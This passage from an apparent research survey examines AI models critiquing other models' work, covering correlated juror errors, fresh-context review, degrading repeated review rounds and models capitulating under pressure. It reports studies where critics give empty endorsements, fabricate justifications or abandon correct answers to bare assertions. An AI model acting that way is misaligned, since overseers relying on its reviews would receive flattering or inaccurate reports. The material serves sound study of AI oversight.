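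This is a serious objection to attributing every shared failure to shared training. The failures still matter, because a judge who relies on a critic is equally badly off whether the critic missed a flaw because it was hard to find or because of shared training. "Difficult" here also means difficult for models, so if nearly all of them had learned the same misconception from the same web pages, an adjustment for difficulty could remove the effect of that misconception too. Difficulty is a better explanation for two models both being wrong than for their choosing the same wrong option, although some wrong options are more tempting than others. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, since a stronger critic may help with a hard question when switching to another company's model of the same strength would not.

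### Juries and panels

A critic may share the error of the model it criticises, so asking several critics and taking a vote seems natural. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested how much voting adds. Each model compared two responses and chose the better one, and the majority decided.

Some juries consisted of one model sampled several times. On a test designed to mislead judges, the correlation between the jurors' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the jurors always err together. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

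Yang and colleagues predicted jury accuracy with a formula that gives each question its own chance of a correct vote. High correlation means that on most questions nearly every juror is right or nearly every juror is wrong. Applying the formula to three judges who are each right 80 percent of the time shows how much is lost:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
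| 0.7 | 80.5% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

On the misleading test, predictions were typically off by about eight percentage points when they assumed independence and by less than one point when they included the correlation.

Juries that mixed models from different families also performed worse than independent jurors would be expected to. A mixed jury can still be better than its members, but counting its votes as independent evidence overstates the strength of that evidence. The jurors all used the same prompt, which may have contributed to the correlation between them.

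In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families write full reviews of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, then compared the results with the human reviews. Individual models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as other humans' scores did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'.

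Even with all eight reviews combined, the models missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The pooled AI reviewers in Litvak's test did much better, catching 93 of 100 planted errors. But a planted error is a definite defect, while a human reviewer's complaint may concern whether the work is new or the experiments are convincing, and some complaints may be wrong. The main measure also gave no credit for weaknesses that only the models raised, so it may understate how useful the panel's reviews are.

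Wei and colleagues also followed the process through the authors' replies, the discussion among reviewers and the final decision. The models moved together at each stage, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that when models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Reading the reviews therefore made the panel look more certain without making it more accurate, at least when accuracy is measured against human ratings.

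In another experiment, nine models decided whether to accept each paper. According to Newsroom America, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read the human reviews. The comparison favours the human reviews because the conference had based its decisions on them. Still, the 11.2 percent shows that nine models can all reach the same decision, against the conference's, on about one paper in nine.

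Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, instructions that discouraged conformity and prompts that pointed out weaknesses the models had missed. None of the remedies both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

### The same model in a fresh context

Different models may be less independent than they look, so the same model in a new session is also worth considering as a critic. When a model reviews its work in the original conversation, its plan and justifications are still in context. A new session removes them, although the model's knowledge stays the same.

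Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song scored each reviewing method by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent. A single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. A reviewer that had the context of the original work scored 23.8 percent, and the fresh session's lead over it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7 percent.

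The first version of Song's paper reported an advantage over all three alternatives, but later runs did not confirm most of it. So a fresh session seems to help mainly when someone has already asked for a review in the old one. Lu and colleagues' results also suggest a limit. Their models checked their own answers under a new prompt that attributed the work to a student, but the strongest gained almost nothing.

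Same-model critique has a better record when the critic can consult external evidence. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had one model attempt office tasks, such as writing a report from a folder of files, ten times each. The same model then checked the ten results in fresh contexts, using tools to open the source files and redo calculations. In one context, it investigated the points on which the results differed. In another, it looked for errors in what they all had in common, and in a third, it weighed the findings and planned a revision.

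In one example, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and a third gives 120 million dollars, so a vote would choose 100 million. The critic checks the file history and finds that this figure comes from a draft that a later report replaced. It also finds from the source file that the revenue should be in euros, which all three attempts got wrong.

Across five sets of tasks, this procedure improved on a single attempt by an average of 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 with Claude Opus 4.8. On one set, when all ten Opus attempts agreed on a value, graders judged it wrong 34 percent of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value 74 percent of the time, but the most common value was right only 47 percent of the time.

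*VeriHarness* therefore shows that a model can find its own errors without help from another model, but not that a fresh context is enough. The critic also had ten attempts to compare, access to the evidence, and a library of human-written instructions on how such work tends to go wrong. A version with the same tools but without the instructions and the fixed procedure got only about half of the improvement that came from choosing the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues did not test a different model as the critic, so the experiment doesn't show which would have done better. Zinner compared changing the route to the evidence with changing the model. He expected the new route to help more, but in two tests it helped less.

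Anthropic's own code review also relies on fresh contexts. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code and that another instance of Claude reviews each change. Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that engineers later had to undo fell by more than 40 percent. The process also includes automatic tests and a separate security review, so the fresh context can account for only part of the improvement.

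### Independence or capability

The advantage of a critic from another family could come partly from differences in skill. In Lu and colleagues' study, a strong model that checks itself is checking a strong model's answers, while the models it checks from other families are weaker on average. Verifier gain tends to be higher for weaker models because they leave more room for improvement. A critic that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones is equally good at spotting errors whichever model it checks, but its gain is 0.22 with a model that is right 60 percent of the time and only 0.06 with one that is right 90 percent of the time.

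The share of wrong answers that the critic accepts isn't affected by this arithmetic, and it was also higher when models checked themselves. But a strong author's remaining mistakes may be harder for any critic to spot, and they will be harder still if the author has already checked its work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed their own draft programs, which helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude. Claude had spent 86 seconds on each task and GPT-5.5 only 39, so the most likely explanation is that Claude had already found the errors that a review would catch.

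Critics also vary a great deal in skill. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four models reviewed 200 published articles, each with one flaw planted by researchers. The worst model caught 17.0 percent of the flaws and the best caught 60.5 percent. Someone who replaced the worst with the best would see a large improvement and might credit it to diversity rather than skill.

Goel and colleagues offer the best evidence that skill is not the whole explanation. After they controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, all nine judges still tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with remaining correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. They didn't control for how hard each mistake was to spot, and the effect was greater for small judges than for large ones. Still, the result suggests that a critic's resemblance to the model it criticises weakens its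 criticism, separately from any lack of skill.

A cleaner test would give two equally skilled critics the same wrong answers from one model, with only one of the critics coming from that model's family. Comparisons within one family can't do this. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude models of different sizes reviewed three plausible changes to programs at every effort setting. All 27 reviews accepted the change, although two of the three changes were wrong. Using a larger model or more effort didn't catch the errors, but they may have been hard enough that a critic from another developer would have missed them too.

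Evidence from everyday use has the same gap. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. That is a good reason to keep using the second model. But paddo would need to know how many of those bugs another review by Claude would have found before crediting the second model's independence.

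## What a critic produces when it is asked again

A second review may find a bug because the reviewer is a different model, or simply because somebody looked again. Looking again takes little effort, and many tools do it automatically, but later objections are often worse than the first ones.

Suppose the author of the cyclist's argument has fixed step 3 and now correctly concludes that she gets home at 4 pm. A critic that has to write something more might offer any of these:

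- "She would rest in the town first, so she gets home later." This is an invented flaw, since the problem says she turns round at once.
- "The answer should give the date as well as the time." This is a smaller flaw than the first one, and fixing it would change nothing that matters.
- "An average speed has to reflect the time spent at each speed." This is the old objection in new words, and the author has already dealt with it.
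- "The author's reply called the mistake a rounding error, which it wasn't." This may well be true, but the critic has drifted from the argument to the conversation about it.

If the author fixes real flaws between rounds, a larger share of the critic's objections will be wrong in later rounds even if the critic hasn't changed, because fewer real flaws remain (the base-rate effect). Having the critic review the same unchanged work twice helps separate this effect from a decline in the critic itself.

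### A second round on unchanged work

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested repeated review on the 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts from the earlier fresh-session study, which contain 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 was the critic in every condition. In the baseline, it reviewed each piece once in a fresh session. In the other three conditions, a second session also reviewed the piece, and Song pooled the findings from both rounds. The second session saw the piece with the first reviewer's questions, with those questions and an author's answers, or on its own.

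| Condition | True findings | False findings | Duplicates | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
| Second review with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.293 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |
| Fresh second review | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |

The counts are averages per piece, and each piece had five planted errors. A "duplicate" is a further finding about a planted error the critic already found. A "false" finding matches no planted error, so it could be a real flaw in the original piece, although Song checked 20 borderline cases and judged all 20 false. The single review scores higher here than in the earlier study because Song improved the program that matches findings to errors, which had mishandled Korean word endings.

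A second round did find more. With questions and answers, recall rose from 53 to 61 percent, but the critic paid for it with more than three extra false findings per piece. The paper gives two exchange rates for this, four or five false findings for each new true one in one passage and nine in another. The second is right for the condition with questions and answers, where the second round added 0.37 true findings and 3.24 false ones. The same calculation gives about twelve to one with questions only and ten to one for the fresh review. In the first round, the ratio was only two to one. (The lower figure in the paper may be the number of new false findings per piece, which is between three and five.)

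### Does pressure explain the false findings?

Song attributes the decline to "false positive pressure". On this account, the critic finds all the errors it can in the first round, then makes up flaws when it must still report something. In one piece of code, the critic found three planted errors in the first round and reported seven more problems in the second, but only one of the seven was genuine. The other six included speculative worries about performance, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases.

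The fresh second reviewer produced the most false findings of any condition, which is a serious problem for this explanation. It received only the piece, with no indication that an earlier review existed, so it can't have been under pressure to find something new.

One review produced 9.3 findings per piece, and the two reviews in the fresh condition together produced 18.4, about twice as many. The second reviewer seems to have behaved just like the first, finding mostly the same true errors. A true error counts once however many reviews find it, but every false finding counts, so pooling two unfiltered reviews lowers precision even if neither reviewer is worse than usual.

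Pressure could still be at work in the other two conditions, where the second reviewer knew of an earlier exchange. In the version with answers, the prompt explicitly asked for new errors. If pressure made the critic invent flaws, a larger share of its second-round findings should be false. Subtracting the single review's averages from the pooled ones gives a rough check:

| Findings | True and new | False | Duplicate |
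|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 28% | 56% | 15% |
| Added with questions | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| Added with questions and answers | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Added by a fresh review | 5% | 49% | 46% |

The share of false findings rose only in the condition with questions alone, and only modestly. In all three conditions, the main change was that repeats replaced true discoveries. This critic reported false findings from the beginning, and the change in its output is better explained by it running out of new things to find than by it starting to make things up.

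Duplicates are much easier to remove than false objections. Duplicates made up 15 percent of findings after one review and 30 percent after a fresh repeat, and Song counts each of them against precision. Based on the average counts, merging duplicates before scoring would give an F1 of roughly 0.41 for one review, 0.37 for the second round with questions and answers, and 0.35 for the fresh repeat. One review would still score highest, but its lead would shrink by about two-fifths.

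Song concludes that one round is best, and advises anyone with spare computing power to run independent reviews in parallel. That advice is hard to reconcile with the result for the fresh condition, which consisted of two independent reviews and scored lowest. Parallel reviews did better with a vote. When Song ran three single reviews and kept only the findings that at least two of them made, F1 was 0.393, slightly above the 0.376 for one review. The paper reports a significance test comparing the vote with the second round with questions and answers, but none comparing it with a single review.

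There are other reasons to be cautious about "exactly one". The fresh condition had one run per piece, while the other conditions had three. The evidence on a third round comes from a pilot on ten pieces, where F1 fell from 0.270 with two rounds to 0.216 with three. Every critic was the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a different model would have run out of true objections as quickly.

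### Smaller flaws

Good measurements of objections becoming more trivial are hard to find. Planted-error tests score each objection as true or false, and a nitpick about something nobody planted counts as false. A critic that moved from serious flaws to real but trivial ones would therefore look as if it were inventing flaws. Some of Song's second-round findings, such as the suggestions about style, may be real but trivial objections.

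The critic's own severity labels help somewhat in telling true findings from false ones. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, an October follow-up on the same 30 pieces, Song (2026) had models from OpenAI and Google review Claude's work. These critics labelled 70 percent of their true findings major or critical, but also 55 percent of their false ones. For Claude's own reviews, the figures were 55 and 28 percent. Someone who read only the findings labelled major or critical would avoid many false ones but also miss many true ones.

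In day-to-day programming, most findings seem to be minor. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) covers 111 reports that an AI reviewer wrote on 20 specifications, plans and other documents. Of the 508 findings in those reports, 75 were serious enough to block the work. Serious findings could also appear late, as in six cases where the reviewer blocked a revised document after finding no reason to block an earlier version.

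### Drift from the work to the conversation

In the pilot, Song noticed the second reviewer drifting from the work to the author's answers, which the first version of the prompt had also asked it to check. In one case, three of its four new findings were about the answers. One was a fair objection that a fix the author had suggested contained a type mismatch, but the code under review didn't include that fix.

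Song then told the reviewer to treat the answers as background and not to criticise them. False findings fell from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece, which Song takes as a sign that the problem is not just the wording of the prompt. But if reading the conversation were a major cause of false findings, the condition with answers should have had the most in the main experiment, and it had the fewest of the three. Drift did occur in the pilot, but the new prompt probably dealt with most of it.

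The longer models discuss a problem, the more chances they have to drift away from it. *Stay Focused* (2025) measured how often groups of models drifted over several turns in a way that made the result worse. This happened in 76 to 89 percent of discussions on open-ended writing tasks and in 7 to 21 percent on highly complex tasks. Eight people read 170 of the discussions that had drifted. The most common fault was lack of progress (35 percent), followed by poor feedback (26 percent) and lack of clarity (25 percent). A method for steering the models back repaired 31 percent of the cases.

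A critic of an essay or a research proposal probably needs more protection against drift than a critic of a proof. The simplest protection is requiring the critic to name the line or step each objection concerns, and discarding any objection that points to something in the replies.

### Measuring whether anything new was said

Planted errors help detect repeated objections only when those objections are true. A more general approach is to compare meanings numerically, as Lu and colleagues did with solutions, and measure how close later arguments are to earlier ones.

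In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (August 2026), Ji used this to study panels that judge whether evidence supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 played a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Each gave a verdict with reasons, read the others' reasons and answered again. Across about 61,000 second-round arguments, the median distance from what the panel had already said was 0.068, where 0 means nothing was new. The median distance from an agent's own first argument was 0.145, so part of what was new to an agent had come from the other two.

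In a sample of 3,000 arguments, those that scored higher for new material were less likely to be correct (a correlation of −0.21). Ji attributes this to agents bringing in more new material on hard claims, where they are also more likely to be wrong. None of the other qualities Ji measured, such as coherence or hedging, predicted correctness more strongly.

The low novelty is partly due to the task, because three agents with one claim and one fixed set of evidence have little left to say after the first round. A second round may also help without new arguments, by making an agent weigh the existing ones differently. On one of the six sets of claims, panels were right 83.6 percent of the time when their agents could see the earlier arguments and 78.8 percent when they couldn't. But rewriting the agents' instructions left many errors uncorrected. On 120 new claims, the panel got the same 49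 wrong under the original instructions and all seven of Ji's rewrites.

If critics repeat themselves, an obvious remedy is to tell them not to. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, tested this in July on eight-turn debates between four models from different companies, covering 71 motions in six languages. Another model split each turn into separate arguments. The score for an argument *a* is its similarity to the closest argument *b* from any earlier turn,

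*s*(*a*) = max over earlier *b* of cos(*a*, *b*),

where the cosine is 1 for identical meanings. The score for a turn is the average over its arguments. It tends to rise as a debate goes on, partly because each new argument has more old ones to resemble.

In half the debates, the prompt told each speaker to introduce at least one new argument, example, causal mechanism, effect on some group or trade-off. Similarity fell in all six languages, but by only 0.002 to 0.027, depending on the language and how meaning was measured. A separate AI judge rated the English debates as better argued with this instruction. In Chinese, similarity fell by about as much, but the improvement in ratings could have been chance.

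A measure like this can't distinguish repetition from rebuttal. "The tax would raise rents" and "the tax would not raise rents" are very close in meaning, and a good critic will often answer the first with the second. When people labelled 200 pairs of arguments from Lai's debates for repetition, their labels correlated with the score at only about 0.2. The highest-scoring pairs included rebuttals and refinements as well as plain restatements. Lai recommends using the score to compare large numbers of debates, but not to decide when a debate should end. The same objection applies to Ji's 0.068, since an agent that changed its mind about the same sentence would also score close to zero.

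For comparison, the third reviewer on a mostly human panel still adds many new criticisms. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) counted the separate criticisms in sets of three reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In the latest year, a review made 7.3 criticisms on average, and the third review of a paper added 5.46 that neither of the others had made, down from 6.12 a year earlier. Reviewers' use of AI may have contributed to the fall, but the counts can't establish that. A new criticism may also be wrong.

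### When the author revises between rounds

A critic's job is usually to improve the work, so an extra round could be worthwhile even if most of the objections are poor, provided the author can pick out the good ones. The best case for more rounds comes from *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, April 2026). The critic labels each step of the author's solution as correct, partly correct or incorrect and explains what is wrong. The author then writes a new solution, keeping the steps that the critic approved. This repeats until the critic accepts the solution or the maximum number of rounds is reached, which Chen varied from one to four.

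Here are four of the pairings, with figures given as percentages of correct answers. GPQA is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Author | Critic | Test | Author alone | 1 round | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low effort | GPT-5.4, high effort | GPQA | 92.8 | 87.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B | GPQA | 71.5 | 68.2 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 67.7 |
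| Nemotron-3-Super | GLM-5.1 | AIME | 90.2 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | AIME | 11.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 |

GPT-5.4 scored 92.8 percent on GPQA without a critic. It scored about five points lower after one round of criticism, and the seven points it gained between one round and four mostly recovered that loss. Its final score was two points higher than without a critic, a difference of about four questions in a single run, which is within the 3.6-point margin of error Chen gives.

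The other pairings gave similar results. In eight of the 11 for which Chen gives the author's unaided score, the author scored lower after one round of criticism than it did alone, and in five it never matched its unaided score, however many rounds it had. Programming was the worst, with best scores 29 to 64 points below what the author achieved alone. Chen suggests that a critic that can't run a program will miss many of its errors, but that doesn't explain why its comments lower scores so much.

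The three pairings that improved at once were all on AIME, and in each the author model scored very low alone. At least one of those low scores is hard to believe. Chen reports that GPT-5.4 Nano solved 26.7 percent of the problems alone, but 88.9 percent when it made five attempts and took the most common answer. The most common answer can be right only if at least one attempt is right, and a model that is right 26.7 percent of the time would achieve that in five attempts on at most about 79 percent of problems. The two figures probably come from different settings. If so, the apparent gain from 26.7 to 90.0 percent with criticism is weak evidence about the effect of criticism.

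Chen also finds that nine of 11 pairings scored lower at least once when the limit on rounds was raised, though in three of the nine the loss was a single question. A twelfth pairing, which Chen leaves out of this count, improved with every added round, from 38.5 to 50.0 percent on programming problems. Chen names three possible causes of the losses. The critic may object to a correct step, the author may introduce new mistakes while rewriting, or the feedback may become uninformative once the solution is nearly right. The study doesn't measure how much each contributes.

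A critic whose training penalises harmful feedback seems to level off instead. In *ProCrit*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to help another model, the author, detect sarcasm in posts that combine a picture and a caption. During training, the critic gained a point when its feedback led the author to fix a wrong answer, lost one when the author changed its answer and ended up wrong, and got nothing when the feedback made no difference. On the main test, one round of criticism raised F1 from 81.1 to 83.1. F1 then stayed between 82.8 and 83.3 over the next four rounds, so the extra rounds wasted computing power but did no harm. When the author revised its work without a critic, F1 fell to 75.9, so the gain came from the feedback rather than from a second try.

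### When another round pays

Another reading is most useful when the first misses many flaws and the readings differ from one another. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a GPT model check short programs written by a Claude model. The faulty programs had passed the tests both models could see but failed hidden ones, so their flaws were hard to spot. One reading flagged only 10.7 percent of the faulty programs. Eight independent readings together flagged 30.0 percent, with the eighth still adding almost two percentage points. However, the eight readings also flagged 16.0 percent of the programs that passed every test.

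Dong found that each extra point of recall brought roughly the same increase in false alarms throughout. That is a much better trade-off than in Song's experiment, where a single review had already found half of the planted errors. But only about one in ten of the Claude model's programs was faulty in this way, and at that rate the eight readings would still flag more than four sound programs for every faulty one. Some flags on faulty programs may also have been right by luck, because Dong counted any serious objection, whether or not it named the actual fault.

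Improving the critic's instructions can do more than asking it again. Dong added one sentence telling the critic to look for what the visible tests did not cover. A single reading then flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs, up from 10. Flags on sound programs seemed to rise too, by about half as much, though that increase could be chance. The share of programs that passed the hidden tests after one revision didn't clearly improve, so it is unclear whether the extra objections helped the author.

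Someone who has a critic read the same work several times must choose between keeping every objection and keeping only those that recur. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran models five times on the same programs to look for security flaws. When a model found a flaw that a conventional scanner had also found, it found that flaw in all five runs 85 percent of the time. Of the models' other reports, half appeared in only one run and 14 percent in all five. Some of those other reports may be real flaws that the scanner missed, but recurrence is clearly informative, which explains why Song's vote worked. A vote would be wrong for Dong's programs, though, because it would discard the faults that only an occasional reading catches. Keeping every objection suits cases where missing a flaw would be very harmful and someone has time to sort through the objections.

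Another option is to change the critic between rounds. In the October follow-up, Song found that two fresh reviews by Claude together caught 43 percent of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 57 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be chance, so part of the benefit came from using a better critic. The comparison measured only recall, not false alarms. Claude's three runs caught 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors, so a second review by the same model can be worthwhile if the first was unlucky.

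The form of the feedback also matters. Chen compared step-by-step criticism with a version in which the same critic saw only the author's final answer and gave general advice. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9 percent on GPQA with step-by-step criticism and 86.4 percent with general advice. In one mathematics problem, the general advice was to revisit the list of cases and try a different way of counting. The author abandoned a sound method and made a new mistake. The step-by-step critic marked the first four steps correct and found that the fifth counted one case twice, so the author subtracted 1 and got the right answer.

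## When the author or the critic gives way without a reason

Capitulation means giving up a position without having received a good reason. The author in Chen's counting problem capitulated by dropping a sound method after general advice that identified no error in it. A justified concession can look the same from outside, because one side changes its mind in both cases. The difference is that in a justified concession, someone has given a reason that would persuade a careful third party who checks the claims and doesn't care which side wins.

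Suppose the author of the argument still says that the cyclist gets home at 3 pm. In one exchange, the critic points out that the two rides take 1 hour and 3 hours, and the author changes its answer to 4 pm. In another, the critic says only that the answer should be 4 pm, and the author again changes it. Both exchanges end with the right answer, but the concession is justified only in the first, where a third party could check the critic's reason by adding up the hours. In the second, the author might have accepted 5 pm just as readily.

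A critic might also withdraw a correct objection to step 3 because the author says it has double-checked everything, or praise the argument without checking it. So a critic's satisfaction is weak evidence that the author has answered the objection. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model reads real reviews and the authors' replies, then decides whether each reply resolves the concern. Some reviewers say in a second round that they are satisfied, and the instructions forbid treating that as proof.

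A model can also give way partially. *SPINE* (2026), a test of models under sustained pressure, scores each reply from 4 (holds the correct position and rejects the false one) to 0 (asserts the false claim as its own). It separately records whether the reply still includes the correction, because a model can drop the correction without stating the false claim.

### Authors that abandon correct answers

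Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how easily eight models give up multiple-choice answers. They challenged each answer with a different one from another model, so the challenge was wrong whenever the original was right. They presented the challenge either as a user's reply or side by side with the original for the model to compare. The figures are averages over the eight models.

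| Challenge | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be X" | 76% | 93% |
| Neutral request to assess X, no reasoning | 16% | 32% |
| Neutral request to assess X, full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Both answers with reasoning, side by side | 31% | 56% |

A bare assertion overturned more correct answers than a full argument did. Some of this may be obedience, since "the answer should be X" sounds like an instruction from someone who knows, but a confident critic sounds the same way. The same argument persuaded seven of the eight models less easily when they compared the two answers side by side. This format also had the largest gap between wrong answers corrected and correct answers lost.

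A critic's reliability can be a reason to listen to it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) told three small models that an argument came from a source with a strong or poor track record, or from a professor or a member of the public. Track record made more difference to all three models than whether the source was a professor. That is sensible if the record is real, but in this experiment it was only a phrase in the prompt.

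The author's explanation of why it changed its mind doesn't help much in applying the test. Batra and colleagues showed models other models' answers, then made them answer immediately, before they had written any reasoning. Among models that went on to change their answers, 49 to 65 percent already gave the new one at that point. When models reconsidered alone, the figure was 13 to 35 percent. So a model has often decided before it writes its reasoning. The change may still have had a good cause, because the other models' reasoning had more influence than their bare answers. A third party should therefore examine the objection itself.

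### False objections and empty endorsements

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) varied the critic while keeping the author and its first answers fixed. The author, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A critic then accepted or rejected each answer, and the author revised the rejected ones once.

| Critic | Final accuracy | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
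|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | – | – | – | – |
| The author itself | 58% | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The author found the most errors in its own work but also rejected about a third of its right answers, 18 in all. It ignored 15 of these false objections, but gave way to the other three and ended up with a wrong answer each time. If it had done the same with all 18, its final accuracy would have been 43 percent, well below what it achieved with no critic.

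The critics differed most in which answers they rejected, and less clearly in the quality of the repairs that followed. When the author changed an answer, the new one was right in 9 of 35 cases after self-critique and 12 of 24 after gpt-oss-20b's criticism, a difference that could be chance. Repairs also often failed in *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026), where 53 to 94 percent of answers were still wrong after a model had treated the earlier answer as faulty and replaced it.

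Tanveer attributes the pattern to the critic's capability, but the experiment has only one model at each level and each comes from a different developer, so it can't separate the effect of capability from that of independence. The critics also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, and 16 percent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews broke off and were counted as acceptances. Counting them that way would have reduced its false objections as well as its true ones.

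The transcripts contain three kinds of failure, which Tanveer illustrates without estimating how common they are:

- **Fabricated justification.** The critic supplies a rationale that doesn't follow from the author's work. In a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, self-critique relied on an unexplained formula that gives 42, when the answer is 38.
- **Confident error.** The critic says that a correct derivation is wrong. The author had correctly counted 17 circles in a geometry problem. In self-critique, it objected that the 17 sets of three points need not give 17 different circles, and cited the nine-point circle, a well-known circle associated with any triangle. It then revised 17 to 7. A careful third party would have asked which circles coincide before giving up ten of them.
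- **Empty endorsement.** The critic repeats the author's reasoning in polished language and calls it correct. Llama-3.1-8B praised a solution's identification of a region and its calculation of the area, and approved the final answer of 6. The correct answer was 133.

Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98 of the 100 answers, so its approval was almost useless. A more capable critic may start with sound objections and then drop them when the author replies. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) had AI reviewers predict whether a conference had accepted each of 1,963 papers. Another model then replied on the authors' behalf, and the reviewers responded. Adding this exchange lowered the reviewers' F1 by 5 to 10 points in all six comparisons. The model writing the reply could promise new experiments but not run them, so the reviewers may have accepted promises as answers. The longer prompt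 could also explain some of the drop.

### Disagreement collapse

When several models discuss a question, each is both author and critic, and any of them can capitulate. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define disagreement collapse for such discussions. They take the cases where the models disagree at the start and at least one is right. If such a discussion doesn't end with every model giving the right answer, it has collapsed:

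collapse rate = collapsed discussions / discussions that began with a disagreement and at least one right answer.

If 100 discussions begin this way and 20 end in unanimous agreement on the right answer, the rate is 80 percent. The name is somewhat misleading, because the other 80 include discussions where a model that was right kept its answer but failed to persuade the others, as well as those where it gave in.

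Yao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B over five rounds. On questions of everyday knowledge, pairs of models had collapse rates of 80 to 86 percent. Two copies of Qwen scored 83.6 percent after discussion, while one copy working alone scored 85.5 percent. Groups of three had lower collapse rates, of 43 to 52 percent.

Adding a judge reduced the rate for pairs to between 36 and 41 percent. A judge must choose one answer, so no disagreement is left unresolved. Choosing at random between one right and one wrong answer would give a rate of 50 percent. With three debaters, adding a judge didn't consistently reduce the rate.

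Failure was also more closely correlated with echoing among debaters than among judges. GPT-5-mini rated how much each model repeated others without independent reasoning. This rating correlated at 0.90 with how often debaters abandoned correct answers, and at 0.64 with the collapse rate for judges. Part of the debaters' correlation is built in, because an unexplained switch to someone else's answer counts as echoing in the rating.

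### Discussion compared with working alone

A discussion gives each model other models' arguments and a second chance at the problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these two effects using teams of ten copies of one small model. In the discussion condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning, then revised its own answer twice. In isolated self-correction, each copy revised its answer twice without seeing the others. In a third condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. A vote decided the team's answer in all three conditions.

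| Test | Model | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Isolated self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with unusual numbers | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard science, logic and accounting | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

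Isolated self-correction scored higher than discussion in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Qwen did better on mathematics after reading about unrelated problems than after reading about the one it was solving, which suggests that the improvement over its first answers came mainly from revising them.

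Capitulation may not explain the worst result, Ministral's 20.7 percent. The mathematics test limited each reply to 350 tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that when the other test had the same limit, Ministral wrote such long replies after reading the other copies' reasoning that most were cut off before giving a usable answer. They raised the limit for that test but not for mathematics.

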